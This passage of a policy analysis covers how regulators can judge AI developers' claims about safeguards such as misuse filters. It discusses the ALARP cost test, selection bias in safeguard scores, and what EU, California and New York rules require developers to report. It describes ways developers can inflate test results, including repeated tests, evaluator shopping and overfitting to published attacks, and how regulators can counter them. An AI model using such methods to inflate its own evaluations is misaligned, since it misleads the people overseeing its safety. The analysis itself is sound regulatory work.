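British workplace law requires employers to reduce risks as far as is "reasonably practicable". *ALARP "at a glance"*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, quotes the Court of Appeal's definition from *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949). The employer weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave a measure out only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. The law can therefore require a measure that costs more than the harm it prevents.

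UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views on a pipeline industry website, turns this into a formula. An employer can reject a measure if

cost / benefit > disproportion factor,

where the factor is at least 1. HSE has no fixed method for setting the factor and notes that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on it. But it does say that the greater the risk, the further costs can exceed benefits before the disproportion counts as gross.

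An inflated benefit can mislead a regulator twice under this test. In another invented example, harmful use of a model would cause $1 million of damage a year without safeguards, and the regulator uses a disproportion factor of 2. The regulator first considers safeguard A, which costs $1 million a year and was scored as stopping 52% of attempts but actually stops 37%. It then considers account checks, which cost $0.45 million a year and stop 40% of the attempts that get past any other safeguard.

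| Step (invented example) | Using A's score | Using A's true value |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that A prevents | $0.52m | $0.37m |
| Highest cost the test allows for A | $1.04m | $0.74m |
| Must the developer install A for $1m? | Yes | No |
| Harm that remains if A is installed | $0.48m | $0.63m |
| Further harm that account checks prevent | $0.19m | $0.25m |
| Highest cost the test allows for the checks | $0.38m | $0.50m |
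| Must the developer add the checks for $0.45m? | No | Yes |

A's inflated score makes A look worth requiring, and then makes the remaining risk look so low that the account checks seem unnecessary. The developer spends $1 million a year to prevent $0.37 million of harm. With accurate figures, the regulator would have required only the checks, which would have prevented $0.40 million of harm for less than half the cost.

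The order of the decisions matters too. If the regulator had considered the checks first, it would have required them. A would then have seemed to prevent only 52% of the remaining $0.6 million, or $0.31 million, and would have failed the test despite its inflated score. A regulator should therefore compare combinations of safeguards rather than approve them one at a time in the order developers propose them.

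A higher disproportion factor multiplies the error in the inflated score rather than correcting it. With a factor of 2, a benefit overestimated by $0.15 million raises the highest allowable cost by $0.30 million. But a higher factor does make the regulator less likely to reject the next measure. With a factor of 3, the regulator would have required the checks even if it believed A's score.

Understating the residual risk can also affect the disproportion factor. According to HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, employers compare cost and benefit relative to the baseline risk. If the regulator thinks A has already made the risk small, it may underestimate the next measure's benefit and also apply a smaller disproportion factor to it.

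### Whether regulations deliver what agencies forecast

If regulators choose rules by their estimated net benefit, the optimizer's curse implies that the chosen rules will tend to cost more and achieve less than forecast. The findings of retrospective studies, which compare forecasts with results, do not match this prediction, at least for costs.

*On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) examined 25 environmental and workplace safety rules. The forecast of total cost was too high for 12 of them and too low for six. Selection alone would produce the opposite pattern. But this split is weak evidence of a general tendency, because 18 tosses of a fair coin would produce one at least this uneven about 24% of the time.

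They found that agencies often overestimated total costs because the rules reduced emissions by less than expected, so companies spent less on compliance. The published abstract attributes these errors in quantity to incomplete compliance and to the difficulty of establishing what would have happened without the rule. Where agencies overestimated the cost per unit, unexpected technological innovation seems to have been an important cause.

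An error in quantity affects benefits as well as costs. Suppose an agency expects a rule to remove 100,000 tonnes of pollution, at a cost of $500 and a benefit of $1,500 per tonne. If companies remove only 80,000 tonnes, the cost falls from $50 million to $40 million and the benefit from $150 million to $120 million. Both forecasts were too high, but the ratio of benefit to cost is still 3. An AI regulator would see the same pattern if developers ran a required filter on only 80% of their traffic.

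In *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, Morgenstern (2017) reports nine case studies with 34 comparisons between forecasts and results. The comparisons suggest a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits. The optimizer's curse is consistent with the overestimated benefits but not the overestimated costs. Errors in quantity could explain both. Morgenstern also warns of possible selection bias in which rules researchers study, which is separate from the optimizer's curse that arises when agencies choose which rules to adopt.

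Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, looked for the main reasons the actual costs of 13 major US Environmental Protection Agency rules differed from the forecasts. Their review is about costs, so it can't show whether the agency overestimated the benefits of the rules it chose.

Reviews often summarise such results with the average ratio of forecast to actual cost. This average can exceed 1 even when forecasts are unbiased because, as with cost-effectiveness ratios, it involves dividing by an uncertain cost. Counting how many forecasts were too high can also mislead. If four rules in five cost $0.8 million and the fifth costs $1.8 million, a forecast of $1 million for each rule is right on average but too high 80% of the time.

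These studies therefore neither show nor rule out that the optimizer's curse affects regulation. Cautious cost forecasts or unexpected innovation could outweigh the bias from selecting the option that looks best. A better test would be to record how many alternatives the agency compared for each rule, and check whether net benefits fell further short of forecasts when it compared more.

### What current rules require developers to report

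The most detailed reporting requirements are in the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security covers the most capable models (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, has been able to enforce the underlying obligations since 2 August 2026. It sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission can also evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

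A developer that follows the code sends the AI Office a report before it releases a model. The report must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks, an explanation of how the developer ran and scored the tests, and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It must also describe every safety mitigation the developer has implemented, along with its limitations.

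The code does not explicitly require developers to report the safeguards they tested and rejected, but the AI Office might still obtain this information. The code treats a model with different safeguards as different versions of the same model and requires a comparison of scores across versions, so the office could argue that the rejected safeguards' scores are relevant. Developers must also keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk management and justify certain choices of method if the office asks.

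Another provision gives developers a reason to correct for selection. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must include a safety margin that accounts for uncertainty about how well the safeguards work and for the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". If the scores of winning safeguards have been 3 points too high on average, the margin should cover at least those 3 points, plus an allowance for attackers who find new methods.

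California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). It requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved (Counsel Stack, *California § 22757.12*, 2025). Developers must also describe how they use outside parties to assess whether mitigations work. This section of the law does not specify how many cases a test needs or require developers to report rejected safeguards.

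*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendment to New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. The law will take effect on 1 January 2027. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires nearly the same published summaries as California's law, but it also lets the new state office that will administer the act consider additional reporting requirements. The office could use this power to ask for the number of candidates without a new law.

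| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Test results | Rejected safeguards | Outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Voluntary; the AI Act's obligations are enforceable | All relevant results, sent to the AI Office | No explicit duty to report | Expected, with exceptions |
| SB 53 | In force | Published summaries | No duty in the reporting section | Developers disclose its extent |
| RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Published summaries | No duty, but the state office could add one | Developers disclose its extent |

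Both state laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that accurately reports the winning safeguard's score without mentioning the losing scores might well qualify for this exemption. A regulator that wants to know about selection should therefore ask about it directly.

### Disclosing the number of candidates

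Disclosure is the easiest requirement to meet, since a developer that follows good practice already has a record of its candidate safeguards. Chen and colleagues counted their agents' attempts, which shows that disclosure is practical even for a large search.

Publishing the number reveals little, but descriptions of rejected safeguards could help rivals or attackers. Developers could publish only the number and send the details to the regulator in confidence. California and New York already allow developers to redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. A developer that does so must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

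The number is easy to manipulate if the rules don't define a candidate. A developer could count ten versions of a filter with different thresholds as one filter, or discard weak versions in unofficial trials before the count begins. A workable definition would include every version whose test score the developer saw before choosing. Someone outside the product team should keep the record. The EU code already separates the executive who monitors risk from those who run research and product development. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines how developers should divide such responsibilities.

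Regulators should correct the forecast for the chosen filter, but they should not treat a large number of tested filters as a sign of misconduct. If the filters' true values have a standard deviation of 2 points and each test has a standard error of 2 points, the best-scoring of ten filters is on average 2.2 points better than the average filter in true value, compared with 1.5 points for the best-scoring of four. If regulators penalised developers for testing more filters, developers would test fewer or conceal some of them, and the filters they installed would be worse.

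A full list of scores is more useful than a number because it helps the regulator estimate how much the candidates really differ. A note of which candidates shared test prompts would help the regulator allow for correlated errors, which reduce the average overestimate.

### Independent retesting

If the chosen safeguard is independently tested on new attacks, sampling luck won't inflate its score on average, however many candidates the developer tried, so the regulator doesn't need to trust the developer's count. In the earlier pass-mark example, a developer with ten filters that each truly stop 93% of attempts has an 82% chance that at least one will score at least 95%. The chosen filter has only a 16% chance of reaching 95% again in a fresh test of the same size.

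The Frontier Model Forum (2025) distinguishes confirmatory assessments, which check how the developer ran its tests and whether its conclusions follow, from robustness assessments, which use independent methods. In a confirmatory assessment, an assessor could verify that a filter scored 95% and still miss that the developer chose it because it scored highest, unless they asked for the other candidates' scores. Testing the filter again would show directly whether luck had raised its score.

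Retesting is much more expensive than disclosure. At the invented price of $500 per red-team attempt used earlier, a 400-attempt test would cost $200,000. Regulators also have few staff. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 people shortly before its powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). New York plans a research centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced systems independently and help review developers' safety frameworks. It is meant to bring together more than 80 researchers (張, 2026, *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查*).

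A regulator that can't retest every claim could retest a random sample. Suppose it retests 20 claims and scores fall by 3 points on average, with a standard deviation of 4 points. The standard error of the average drop is 0.9 points, so the regulator has good reason to subtract about 3 points from similar claims it hasn't retested. The sample has to be random because, if the regulator retested only the most impressive claims, regression to the mean would exaggerate the drop for ordinary ones.

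The EU code relies mainly on qualified independent evaluators. Developers must have them test the model unless it is similar to one already judged safe or the developer searched early and found nobody suitable. Developers may not store or analyse the tests' inputs and outputs without the evaluators' permission. This helps keep the tests new to the developer, so it can't train its next filter on them.

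Developers can still game an independent test by repeating it. If a filter truly stops 93% of attempts and a developer runs four fresh tests on it, there is a 50% chance that at least one will show a rate of 95% or higher. A developer might also hire several evaluators and submit only the most favourable report. The code limits this by requiring developers to provide any available reports from their evaluators and to explain why they chose those evaluators, subject to confidentiality. A regulator should also count failed tests and require a real change to the safeguard before another test.

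### Tests set in advance

A regulator could require developers to specify the test, the number of cases and the pass mark before they see any results. This takes little effort and prevents a developer from running several tests and reporting only the most flattering one. It does not remove the bias from choosing among safeguards, because if a developer runs ten filters through the same preset test and picks the best, that filter's score is still inflated.

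If the regulator also publishes the test questions, developers can train their safeguards on them. The safeguards may then fail on other attacks, as happened when Chen and colleagues' agents developed a defence against prompt injection using a single benchmark. A regulator can reduce this risk by announcing the types of attack and the scoring rules while keeping the actual attacks secret and replacing them regularly. Developers then know what standard they have to meet but have less opportunity to fit their safeguards to particular prompts. Replacing the attacks does make results from different years harder to compare.

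The EU code supports parts of this approach. Its examples of sound evaluation include large enough samples, measures of statistical significance, and keeping test data out of training. It also requires more thorough testing of safeguards when the decision to release a model depends more on them.

A regulator with a small budget should probably require every developer to submit a confidential list of all its scores, and pay for independent tests only where a release depends on the claimed figure. If a model would be acceptable even with a filter that stops only 90% of attempts, whether the true figure is 92% or 95% matters little. If the filter must stop at least 94%, a retest could change the decision.

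### Whether caution favours tested or unproven safeguards

Regulators may have to choose between a well-tested safeguard with a moderate benefit and a new one that might be much better. People can argue for either choice on grounds of caution.

The argument for the tested safeguard is that a regulator can estimate its residual risk more reliably. Suppose two safeguards are each estimated, after correction, to stop 40% of attempts, but the remaining standard deviation is 4.5 percentage points for the tested one and 12 for the new one. The chance that the safeguard actually stops less than 30% is about 1% for the tested one and 20% for the new one. A regulator's mistake also affects more people than a company's. If every developer has to install the same weak safeguard, an attacker who learns to evade it can misuse all their models.

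British workplace regulation takes a similar approach. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* says that the regulator expects employers to apply relevant good practice as a minimum and does not normally accept less protection than good practice would provide.

The argument for the new safeguard is strongest when the tested one isn't good enough. If an acceptable level of risk requires stopping at least 50% of attempts, the tested safeguard has about a 1% chance of doing so and the new one a 20% chance. If only well-tested safeguards count towards compliance, developers also have little reason to gather evidence about others, so the same safeguards can remain the only ones that count. The EU code pushes developers towards newer methods. It often sets the standard at the "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond best practice, and it invokes the precautionary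 principle for risks that science cannot yet fully assess.

However, a 20% chance of adequate protection is a poor reason to release a dangerous model. The regulator can also delay or restrict the release, and under the EU code, developers must not proceed while they judge the risk unacceptable. It therefore makes more sense to test the new safeguard quickly, or add it to the tested one, than to rely on it alone.

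Testing is also worth more to a regulator than to a single company. If ten similar companies would follow the result, the $45,000 retest of safeguard A described earlier is worth about $560,000 a year instead of $56,000. A regulator could therefore require B for now, pay for the retest of A, and let developers switch to any safeguard that does at least as well as B in an independent test.
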